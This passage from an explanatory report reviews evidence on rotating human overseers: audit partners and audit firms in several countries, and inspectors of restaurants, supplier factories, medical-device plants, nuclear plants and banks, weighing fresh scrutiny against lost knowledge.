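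These explanations call for different arrangements. If outgoing partners are stricter because they fear what a successor will find, rotation works only if the successor has the time and authority to reopen old decisions and everyone knows it. If they are stricter because they no longer need the client's goodwill, a fixed departure date is enough. Under either explanation, audits seem to improve around the time of a rotation and may improve less in the years between.

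Tianyu Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, told ACCA that the results were no surprise given the importance of *guanxi*, or personal relationships, in China. Zhang thinks a long relationship between auditor and client may encourage collusion. The adjustment rates can't show whether the partners in the middle years were colluding, had grown used to the client or were just busy.

### Partners with little time left in Italy

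The deterrent effect also depends on who takes over next. European law requires companies to change their audit firm as well as their partner. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* notes that American regulators rejected the firm requirement. Where both rules apply, the firm's departure can cut a new partner's term short. In Italy, a firm may audit a listed company for nine years and a partner may lead the audit for seven, so a partner who takes over in the eighth year has only two years with the client.

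Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found that audit quality was lower when the partner could expect a shorter term with the client. They suggest this is because the partner can expect less future reward from learning about the client, the predecessor doesn't pass on enough unwritten knowledge, and the successor doesn't monitor the earlier work closely enough.

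All three reasons could apply to the same partner, and an association alone can't separate their effects. Firms might also give their best people to clients they expect to keep. Still, the Italian result is a reason not to assume that every new partner is an improvement. A partner who spends one of two years learning about the company has little time to use that knowledge, and the prospect of a successor deters careless work only if the current partner expects the successor to check it.

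### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The Chinese study counted corrections made before publication, and an American company could have had just as many around a change of partner without any visible change in its accruals or restatements. American restatements can reflect either a new partner's discovery or a new partner's mistake, depending on whether researchers date them by the announcement or by the error.

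The effect of rotation also depends on the other checks on a company. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) examines 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after mandatory rotation, most of all in provinces with weak legal development and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where legal institutions were stronger or where a few large firms dominated the market.

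This comparison is useful because it stays within one country with one rotation rule. A new partner apparently improves audits more where courts, regulators and large firms' internal controls are weaker. Gipper and colleagues found no difference in quality between more and less competitive American cities, even though clients in competitive markets can more easily threaten to switch auditors. The risk of lawsuits and PCAOB inspections may already have kept American partners careful.

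The American sample also came from the firms best equipped to handle a change of partner. They had systems for recording what the team knew about each client, other partners to choose from, and enough staff to work extra hours. Their clients were worth $5.9 billion on average, compared with $107 million for clients of the smaller audit firms that the study left out. At a firm with four partners, the replacement may be the outgoing partner's closest colleague and may know nothing about the industry. We can't tell from the American result which problem would be worse.

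### What the American null result can rule out

The evidence makes a steep average decline in audit quality unlikely at large American firms with a five-year limit on lead partners. If partners usually lost their judgment within three or four years, at least some of the many measures of audit quality should have worsened noticeably.

The study doesn't show what would happen without mandatory rotation. Every company in it was already subject to the rule, so the researchers compared only the early and late years of a partner's term. If the prospect of a successor halved a partner's mistakes in every year of the term, the yearly figures would still be flat, and a researcher would find no effect of tenure even though the rule was working well.

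The study by Gipper and colleagues also cannot show what happens in a partner's tenth or fifteenth year, and they suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. Some evidence on longer terms comes from American non-profits that receive federal money. The law does not limit partner tenure there, although audit firms generally rotate partners after seven years. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) studied auditors' reports on these organisations' internal controls and found signs that long-serving partners had become too close to their clients. However, non-profits face less scrutiny from investors, so the length of the term may not be the only reason.

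Rare disasters are also hard to detect in averages. If one partner in 500 gradually gave in to a client, as Andersen's partners did at Waste Management, the average accruals of 3,333 companies would hardly change, but that client's investors could lose far more than the cost of rotation.

*Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026) reviews the research on changing audit partners and changing audit firms, and suggests that changing partners may be a more balanced way to protect auditors' independence. The American evidence gives regulators little reason to expect that limiting a lead auditor's term to less than five years would improve audits. It doesn't show how removing the limit would affect them, because every company in the study had one.

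## Rotating the audit firm

When only the engagement partner changes, the audit firm keeps its fees, its methods and most of its team. Firm rotation requires the company to hire a different audit firm after a set number of years, so the old firm loses the fees and a new team brings its own methods. The new auditors have no past approvals to defend, but they also don't know the company well.

### Terms, tenders and joint audits

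*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) describes the European Union's rotation rule, Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016. A firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for up to ten years, though member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or up to 24 if it appoints more than one firm to audit it jointly. In exceptional cases the national regulator can add two more years. The firm must then wait four years before auditing the company again.

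In a tender, audit firms bid for the work, and the current auditor can bid too. If it wins, the company has compared prices and proposals, but the same firm keeps checking accounts that rest on its own earlier judgments. Arthur Andersen had audited Waste Management since before 1971, so a ten-year limit would have removed it by 1981. A 20-year limit would have let it stay until about 1991, three years after members of its team recognised the company's aggressive accounting.

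In a joint audit, two or more firms examine the same accounts and sign one report. The company can replace one firm while another stays, so some knowledge of the business survives each change. However, few companies have adopted joint audits. Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics' *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), prepared for the European Commission, found that the reform increased the number of joint audits only in Bulgaria, where they are compulsory for banks, insurers and pension funds.

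The study also found 17 different sets of rotation terms in 28 countries, the EU members and Norway. These are some of the limits, in years:

| Country | Usual limit | With a tender | With joint audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| France | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Belgium | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| Spain | 10 | No extension | 14 |
| Netherlands | 10 | No extension | No extension |
| Italy | 9 | No extension | No extension |
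| Bulgaria | 7 | No extension | 12 |

According to Board Agenda (2017), Poland had the strictest limit in 2017, at five years with no extension. By 2022 it had raised the limit to ten years. Differences between national limits are awkward for international groups, whose subsidiaries may have to change auditors at different times. Regulators in five countries wanted fewer options. Italy's regulator, which had the longest experience of firm rotation, proposed a common limit of five years.

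### Who adopted, dropped or refused the rule

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. At first a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Since 2006 each appointment has lasted nine years, so the auditor no longer has to please the company every third year to keep the work.

Other countries abandoned mandatory firm rotation sooner. Spain had a firm rotation rule from 1989 to 1995, and later had to bring one back under the European reform. South Korea began requiring firm rotation as well as partner rotation in 2006, and dropped the firm requirement in 2010 (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*).

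The United States has twice considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms. In 2003 the GAO concluded that compulsory rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to strengthen auditors' independence, and preferred to see first how well the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms worked (quoted in Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). When the PCAOB raised the question again in 2011, it received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the idea anyway, after what *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (Tysiac) describes as pushback from legislators.

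South Africa's audit regulator announced in 2017 that companies would have to rotate audit firms from 2023. In May 2023 the country's Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside because the regulator had no legal power to make it. By then some companies had changed auditors. Before the deadline, finance directors, auditors and fund managers had warned researchers about the cost. Audit committee chairs whose companies had changed early were more positive. According to Florio, a 2022 study by Harber and colleagues found them "impressed by the better-than-expected benefits" of a new firm's questions, and less troubled than they had expected by the loss of the old firm's knowledge. But companies that changed early may have been more open to rotation than most.

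### The best case for each side

Regulators who favour firm rotation point to the weaknesses of partner rotation. In 2010 the European Commission argued that familiarity could persist after a change of partner, and that a new partner was unlikely to criticise a colleague's work. A partner at a rival firm can be more candid, which should also make the outgoing auditors more careful.

Firm rotation also reduces the fees an auditor could lose by objecting. Suppose a company pays €2 million a year for its audit. A firm that expects to stay for another 20 years risks €40 million in fees if it angers the managers, while a firm with two years left in a ten-year term risks €4 million.

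Poland's audit regulator told Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics that many of the breaches reported to it involved auditors who were too close to their clients. It said serious irregularities or fraud went undetected particularly when the same auditor had served for more than seven years. This offers some support for rotation, but the regulator mostly sees cases that went wrong, and their study doesn't give the number of long-serving auditors with clean records.

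Investors can't watch the audit, so they have to trust that the auditor is independent. A rotation rule that applies to every company also spares them from guessing why one changed auditors. In a Dutch survey by de Jong and colleagues, auditors of listed companies were less likely than other respondents, who included investors, to think that ten years was too long.

Audit firms and many companies reply that a change of firm loses more knowledge than a change of partner, because the whole team leaves. With a fixed departure date, the new firm also has less reason to learn things it can't use for another client. The company has to run a tender and explain its systems again, even if its audit committee was satisfied with the old firm.

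Large companies may also have little choice. An audit firm may decide not to bid because it would have to stop selling the company other services that auditors are not allowed to provide. Some companies in Finland and Ireland struggled to find two eligible bidders, or even one. Smaller audit firms also see the cost of rotation, but some welcome the opportunity. Herbinet, speaking for one of them, told Board Agenda that getting to know a new client takes "a significant upfront investment", which the firm would gladly make if it led to more competition.

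### What Italian companies gained from a new firm

Italy has required rotation of both audit partners and audit firms since 2006, so researchers can compare a new partner from the same firm with a new partner from a different one. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio did this in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, using 1,100 annual accounts of 227 companies from 2006 to 2012. Their sample included 74 compulsory changes of partner within the same firm and 76 compulsory changes of firm.

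The study measured audit quality by how much unusual working capital, accruals and revenue the accounts contained. After a change of partner, the average was 36% lower for working capital and 26% lower for the other two. The figures did not improve further when the new partner came from a rival firm, although they should have if the firm also mattered. For working capital, the change of firm seemed to cancel some of the improvement.

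Investors' reactions followed a similar pattern. Share returns tracked reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, but a change of firm reduced that gain. This result disappeared when Horton and colleagues compared only the year of the change with the year before. The three accounting results held up better, though two became less certain.

One explanation is that changing firms brings a fresh look but loses enough knowledge to cancel the benefit. This is consistent with the figures from 1993 to 2004, when only firms had to rotate. Horton and colleagues found 63 compulsory changes of firm in that period and no improvement in their main test.

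Another possibility is that partner rotation works in Italy because audit firms must rotate too. An Italian partner knows that a rival firm will take over within nine years, so both the outgoing and the incoming partner have a reason to correct errors before then. American partners face no such deadline, and Gipper and colleagues found that rotating them made almost no difference to audit quality. This contrast suggests that firm rotation matters, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so the explanation can't be tested there.

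The timing may also have made partner rotation look more effective than it usually is. Of the 150 partner changes, including those that came with a new firm, 40 took place in 2006, when the new rule removed every partner who had served six years or more. Some of them had probably stayed longer than American law allows, so their replacements may have had more to correct.

### Fees and caution over a nine-year term

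Cameran and colleagues studied how audits change over an Italian audit firm's whole term. In a 2015 study, they found that auditors were less conservative in their first three years than in the next six. Conservative accounting means recording likely losses promptly but waiting for firmer evidence before recording gains. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in a 2016 study that auditors were more conservative in their last three years than in the previous six.

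Horton and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this. Auditors may get better as they learn about the client, which favors long terms, or they may become stricter because a rival is about to see their work, which favors rotation. The 2015 study found that fees and effort rose before a compulsory change. The extra effort would fit the second explanation, but a departing firm might also raise its fees because it no longer has to win a renewal.

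Horton and colleagues read the 2015 study and a study by Corbella and colleagues as finding no significant difference in quality in the year of the change or the year before it. Florio, who co-wrote the Corbella study, counts it as evidence that rotation helps, and reads the 2015 study as showing an improvement only at companies whose auditors were outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The Italian evidence is therefore less clear than either side's summary suggests.

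Results from other countries that have had the rule are also mixed. In Spain, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) compared years with and without compulsory rotation and found no significant difference in auditors' incentives to issue biased reports. In South Korea, Kim and Yi found that audits improved after the rule was introduced, but later studies found that audits were worse under the rule and improved after its repeal.

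### The Dutch rush to change auditors

Dutch companies began changing auditors early because of a law that never took effect. In 2012 the Netherlands adopted an eight-year limit on how long a company could keep the same audit firm, due to start in 2014. The government postponed it to 2016, then dropped it in favour of the European rule. By then many companies had already changed firms. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 listed companies did so at least once between the 2012 and 2016 accounts.

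De Jong and colleagues searched the annual reports for seven possible signs of a strict auditor, such as a late report, a change in accounting policy or an audit opinion that was less than clean. Only one was clearly linked to rotation. Companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down an asset in the old firm's last year. The researchers had expected departing auditors to be stricter, but now suggest that a firm may care less about an audit it is about to lose. That could be right, but there were only 48 profit warnings and write-downs in five years, and when researchers check seven signs in several kinds of year, one is quite likely to stand out by chance.

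De Jong and colleagues also conclude that errors are more likely in first-year audits, based on a survey of auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts rather than a count of actual errors. About 57% of respondents agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in a new auditor's first year, while 18% disagreed. Yet 66% supported a maximum term for audit firms. The two opinions are compatible if people think later independence is worth a bad first year. About 70% thought the European rules helped against the familiarity threat, but only 39% thought they improved audit quality.

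One respondent estimated that an auditor needs three years to understand a client properly, then has four balanced years before the approaching end of the term affects the last two. On that estimate, a firm works at its best for less than half of the nine years.

Lower fees make the first year harder. The median fee fell by about 4% when a new firm took over. At companies in the AEX index, the 25 largest on the Amsterdam exchange, the average fee fell by 9.4%. De Jong and colleagues call this the "trophy client effect", in which firms offer low prices to win a famous client. One respondent said that bids were often 50% below cost in the first year. A new firm has more work than its predecessor, so a discount gives it a reason to save hours just when it needs more. At least one company used the change to reduce the audits of its subsidiaries to the legal minimum.

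In the wider European study by Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics, 28% of companies that had held a tender reported lower audit costs, 8% reported higher costs and 46% saw no noticeable change. Costs fell by 3% on average. Some audit committee members said that later price rises and extra charges had offset some or all of the early saving. The figures cover only what companies pay, not the unpaid hours a new firm spends learning about its client.

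### New firms list different risks

In at least 17 of the first-year audits in the Netherlands, the auditors listed being new to the company as a key audit matter. Key audit matters are the issues that the published audit report identifies as most significant in that year's audit. The auditor selects them from the issues that were discussed with the people who oversee the company's management and that needed significant attention. The list shows outsiders where the auditor focused, which they can rarely see.

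Federsel's *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* compared these lists from one year to the next, using 6,103 firm-years (one company's report for one year) from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. The list had noticeably more new topics when a company changed its audit firm, but stayed much the same when only the partner changed. The result held whether or not the law had forced the change, and the extra new topics appeared mainly in the first year.

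Federsel suggests that audit firms' standard methods leave an individual partner little room to take a different view. The rest of the team also tends to rotate gradually, so a new partner inherits colleagues who helped to draw up the old list. If the firm's checklist determines what the team examines, a new partner may look at the same things as the last one, even though rotation is meant to bring in fresh eyes.

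This is compatible with the Italian study, in which the partner mattered and the firm didn't, because the two studies measured different things. Federsel measured which subjects auditors chose to highlight, while Horton and colleagues measured what remained in the accounts after the audit. A new firm could highlight different subjects and still miss just as many errors, while a new partner could test the same subjects more thoroughly.

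A new audit firm may highlight different topics without improving the audit, because it may drop the topic that mattered most. Suppose the old firm always highlighted the value of businesses the company had bought, and the new firm highlights revenue instead. If managers were inflating the value of those businesses, the audit has become worse. Part of the change may also be style, since audit firms write reports differently. To show an improvement, researchers would have to find that the new topics led to more corrections, or that errors were later discovered more often in those areas than in the ones the new firm had dropped.

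### Rotation in the laboratory

Experimenters can decide at random which auditors have to rotate, so their results aren't skewed by troubled companies changing auditors more often. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had participants play auditors. Some had to leave a client after a set time, while others could stay. Those who had to rotate were less willing to issue reports biased in the managers' favour.

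This laboratory evidence supports the argument that the prospect of future fees makes auditors lenient. It provides much less evidence about the drawbacks of rotation, since a simplified client has no complicated subsidiaries for a new auditor to learn about.

In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) tested whether the auditor's frame of mind also matters. They asked some participants to assess how honest managers were, and others to take a more sceptical view and assess how dishonest managers were. Rotation improved the audits when participants assessed honesty, but not when they assessed dishonesty.

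An organisation that already trains its overseers to be suspicious may therefore gain less from replacing them. Based on the experiment, differences in auditors' scepticism could also explain why the same rule might work in one country and not in another, though nobody has shown that they explain the national results.

Rotating the audit firm may improve perceptions of auditors' independence less than its supporters hope. In experiments in Austria, Germany and the United States, people such as bank directors and investors judged how independent auditors were. According to Florio, firm rotation did not make auditors seem more independent than partner rotation did.

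### The balance of 128 studies

Florio reviewed 128 studies of compulsory rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 were favourable, 41 were unfavourable, 33 were neutral, and 11 reached different conclusions about rotating partners and rotating firms. Eighty of the studies concerned firm rotation alone.

The studies behind this near tie differ in quality. Of the 80 studies on firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Many of those, especially in the United States, compared companies that had long kept the same auditor with companies that had recently changed. They usually found better audits after longer tenure, but voluntary changes can make new auditors look worse than they are.

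The evidence was more favourable in countries that had tried the rule. In Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, studies based on company accounts found no harm to audit quality, and more found a benefit than no effect. The main exceptions are Indonesia and South Korea, where most studies supported the decision to abandon the rule. Other reforms made at the same time may explain some of the favourable results.

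None of the 128 studies tested the European Union's rule after it took effect. A later study by Federsel fills part of the gap, but it shows only a change in auditors' attention, not how many errors they found.

### The same few firms

The European reform also aimed to loosen the Big Four's hold on the audits of large companies. In 2011 their share of this market was above 85% in most member states. Compulsory changes of auditor would produce more tenders, giving smaller firms more chances to win.

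The drawback is that smaller firms also have to pay for more bids. They may also lack the international offices that a large company needs. Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics found that about half of the companies that held a tender invited only Big Four firms. Smaller firms made up a smaller share of bidders than of invited firms, and companies often switched from one Big Four firm to another. In the Netherlands, Grant Thornton and Accon AVM had stopped auditing listed companies and similar clients by 2019, and Baker Tilly announced that it would do the same.

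These patterns don't show what would have happened without the rule. To address that, *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a 2026 seminar paper, compares the companies that had to rotate with European companies without publicly traded shares, which were exempt, and with the United States, which had refused the rule. It also uses Italy, where firm rotation was already mandatory, as a comparison. It estimates that the fall in concentration was "limited or absent". Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, likewise describes a market that a few large firms still dominate, with fewer auditors and audit firms than before.

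The shortage of firms also limits how well rotation can protect independence. If conflicts of interest rule out two of the Big Four and no smaller firm can do the work, the company's present auditor has only one possible successor. That successor can still review the accounts afresh, but the company can't reject it for being too lenient or too inexperienced. The two firms may also replace each other at several companies, which gives each a reason not to expose the other's mistakes. Nobody has shown that such restraint is common, but a regulator considering firm rotation should first count the qualified firms that would be free to take over.

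## Rotating inspectors and examiners

Two auditors rarely check the same accounts independently, so researchers can't easily compare their findings. Inspectors are easier to compare, because several may visit the same restaurant or factory within a few years, and each records a list of violations. If the list gets longer whenever a new inspector arrives, the previous one may have been overlooking violations.

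### What a count of violations can show

The basic method is to compare visits to the same site by inspectors who have been there before and by inspectors who haven't. Lasting features of the site, such as its size or location, then can't explain differences in what they find.

A new inspector may report more violations than the last one because they noticed more, because they are stricter, or because they want to make an impression. If an inspector who reports ten violations at every site replaces one who reports six, the count rises by four even if familiarity has no effect. Such differences cancel out if strict and lenient inspectors replace each other equally often, but not if most newcomers are recent recruits with stricter habits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites earlier research suggesting that inexperienced government inspectors tend to report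 everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous.

Managers usually fix some of the problems found at the first inspection, so the second tends to find fewer, whoever carries it out. A researcher who ignored the order of visits could wrongly attribute the drop to a returning inspector's familiarity with the site.

Researchers can adjust for an inspector's strictness using that inspector's reports from other sites, and for repairs using the number of inspections the site has already had. They have a harder time ruling out a new inspector's wish to impress, but they can look for evidence of harm that doesn't come from the inspector's own report, such as a later product recall.

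### Florida restaurants

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied records of Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. After allowing for differences in inspectors' standards, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit.

Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant. In an earlier version of the study, the gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often, which also suggests that familiarity matters. But a newcomer might also list more minor faults to establish authority with the owner, and the violation count would rise either way.

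If inspectors' attention falls as early as the second visit, rotating them only after several years would lose most of the benefit of a new inspector. A restaurant inspectorate could instead send a different person each time, without much extra work if the inspectors work in the same area and the kitchens are easy to understand.

### Supplier factories

Clothing and electronics brands often pay outside auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short and colleagues obtained records from one of the largest firms that do this work, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted only violations that the firm's auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits.

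The average audit found 6.5 violations. When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the expected number fell to 6.2, or about 4% fewer. Other features of the audit made as much difference or more:

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or an agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
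| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |

To separate the auditor's effect from the factory's, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for the number of audits it had already had. Without that adjustment, familiarity would have looked far more harmful than it was, because the second audit found about 0.9 fewer violations than the first, and the fourth about 2.8 fewer.

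The firm told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. It therefore had no obvious tendency to send returning auditors to better factories. The study accounted for auditors' training, age and experience, but unlike Jin and Lee it didn't adjust for each person's own strictness. It may have treated some returning auditors as newcomers because it had no record of their visits before 2004, in which case the true effect of familiarity would be larger than the estimate.

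Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. That is roughly three times the difference associated with a returning auditor, so a company that replaces a well-trained auditor with a poorly trained one to get fresh eyes could end up finding fewer violations.

Auditors with more years at the firm also reported more violations, though the gain shrank over time. Auditing experience therefore seemed to help, even though familiarity with a particular factory seemed to hurt. By moving experienced auditors between sites, an organisation can keep much of the benefit of their experience and limit their familiarity with any one site.

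Short and colleagues could not establish why all-male teams reported less. Auditors they interviewed said the mostly female workers in these factories spoke more openly to women. If that is the reason, a new man on an all-male team may learn no more from the workers than the man he replaced.

The auditing firms had a practical reason not to rotate auditors. Several managers said an auditor who already knew the factory and its staff could finish faster, which lowered the cost. The brands could have influenced which auditors were sent, but very few tried.

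A difference as small as 0.3 violations can matter, depending on which violation the auditor misses. A simple count gives a locked emergency exit the same weight as a poorly stocked first-aid box. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only weeks earlier.

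### Medical-device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to plants that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) judged the investigators' work by later recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product because it is defective or dangerous. The sample had 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

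Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. A good verdict on a first visit was also a reliable sign that the plant would have fewer recalls, but good verdicts became less reliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

The recall results help address the concern that newcomers report more violations only to make a mark. An investigator can lengthen a list with trivial violations, but a longer list would make the plant's products safer only if the extra violations mattered or the closer scrutiny kept the managers careful.

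Ball and colleagues test other explanations in Online Appendices A and B to their paper. The link between familiarity and recalls remained about as strong when they allowed for each investigator's tendencies. It also held when they looked only at routine inspections or only at those checking compliance after earlier problems. A plant's previous verdict did not predict how familiar the next investigator would be with it, though investigators tended to have more experience of plants that made devices in the strictest approval category. The FDA didn't assign investigators at random, so it might still have sent investigators to plants they knew when those plants had risks that the data didn't capture.

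Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to issue the most serious verdict, which requires official action, so they were not simply letting the worst plants off. Siemsen suggested that plant managers may relax their standards as they get to know the investigator. Another possibility is that managers learn what a particular investigator checks and neglect the rest. In either case, some of the harm from familiarity would come from the managers' behaviour, so telling the investigator to concentrate harder wouldn't prevent it.

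The risk of recall rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the return visit was associated with a lower risk. The second result comes from only 423 inspections, and the effect is larger than one would expect if a break only restored fresh eyes. Still, it suggests that an inspectorate may not need to ban investigators from returning. Alternating two investigators could preserve some knowledge of the plant while preventing either from becoming its only regular visitor.

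Ball and colleagues proposed either never sending an investigator to the same plant twice or never sending one twice in a row. INFORMS estimates that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction, for $800,000 in extra travel, or around $8,000 per recall avoided. That would be a bargain if familiarity caused the recalls, but the travel figure leaves out the time new investigators would need to learn about each plant. Only 171 of the inspections were third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain than the 21% figure.

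### Nuclear inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. They work at the plant full time and live nearby, so they see much more than someone who visits once a year. In 1980, Congress worried that they might lose their objectivity through such frequent contact with the plant's staff.

The NRC's answer was to limit how long an inspector could stay at one plant, but it has changed the limit repeatedly. The early history comes from Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, written when Callan was the NRC's top staff official:

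| When the policy began | Longest normal posting | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | 3 years | Protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Reduce turnover and the burden of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Avoid losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Protect objectivity and bring a fresh look |
| 1997 | 7 years | Save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Fill vacant posts |

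The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 after criticism from the GAO. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* estimated that the average inspector would lose $7,700 on a compulsory move because government allowances didn't cover the full cost. The NRC had not yet enforced the moves because it feared that many inspectors would resign. The GAO also found that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant, so one who left after three years might have worked at full proficiency for only one year.

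In 1988 NRC managers returned to a five-year limit on inspectors' postings, partly to get "a fresh and vigorous look" at each plant. Callan later wrote that the limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but gave no figures on whether they reported fewer problems the longer they stayed.

Callan's staffing figures suggest that the limit affected relatively few people at the time. In November 1997, junior residents had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant, and senior residents 2.1 years. In the previous year, 39 of about 175 inspectors had left the programme. With turnover that high, many plants were getting new inspectors anyway, and the greater danger may have been that these inspectors didn't yet know the plant.

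Recruitment problems also led to the latest change. Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). They told staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to assess its effect on objectivity. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities.

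The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, found that the NRC's guidance was inconsistent because one document set a firm limit of seven years and another allowed exceptions. The NRC removed the firm limit and kept the exceptions. Staff later recommended ten years, arguing that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

Some of those safeguards limit residents' social ties. The NRC (2022) discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. Other safeguards broaden residents' experience. The NRC's (2026) rules for fuel facilities require residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, where they can see whether what has become normal at their own site is normal elsewhere.

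The NRC also tracks whether residents get varied experience, as a measure of their objectivity. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the measure received the worst rating, red, for 2025. Aird, who heads the NRC's reactor assessment branch, blamed a government shutdown and expected the rating to recover. Even a good score would only show that inspectors had gained outside experience, not that they reported what they saw.

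Teams from the NRC's regional offices provide a stronger check because they inspect the plant without being stationed there. But the NRC is now making some of these inspections smaller and less frequent, while keeping two residents at each operating plant. Residents may therefore stay longer while fewer outsiders come to catch what they might have missed.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how rotation affects what resident inspectors find at nuclear plants. The NRC could produce one by comparing residents' findings during their postings with those of regional teams at the same plants. Without that comparison, there is little basis for saying that the ten-year limit is safe or that the earlier seven-year limit was safer.

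### Bank examiners stationed inside banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have also long stationed examiners inside the largest American banks. Both agencies have generally moved the lead examiner to another assignment after about five years. Federal law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking paid work at a bank they recently supervised.

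After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture occurs when overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee.

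If capture can begin within three weeks, a five-year limit can't prevent it. The three-week figure is one person's impression, but Beim also criticised how the organisation treated dissent. Rotation may not change that, because a new examiner joins the same organisation and answers to the same superiors.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 as a specialist examiner and assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. In one meeting, a senior official called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", but the supervisors did not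 try to stop it.

The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was right. We can't tell from the recordings whether she judged Goldman's policies better than her colleagues did. But if her account is accurate, the newcomer noticed a problem and it made no difference, because people with more authority disagreed. Rotation would have helped only if it had also replaced those people or given her a way to bypass them.

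The best-measured effect of rotation in bank supervision comes from changing the agency that examines a bank. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a preset schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

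Because the timetable was fixed, weak banks couldn't choose the lenient agency for their next examination, so the study separates the agency's effect from the bank's condition unusually well. It measures a lasting difference in strictness between agencies, but doesn't show that individual examiners grew more lenient over time. Alternating agencies reveals that difference, which rotating examiners within one agency would not.

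### How far the results apply to auditing

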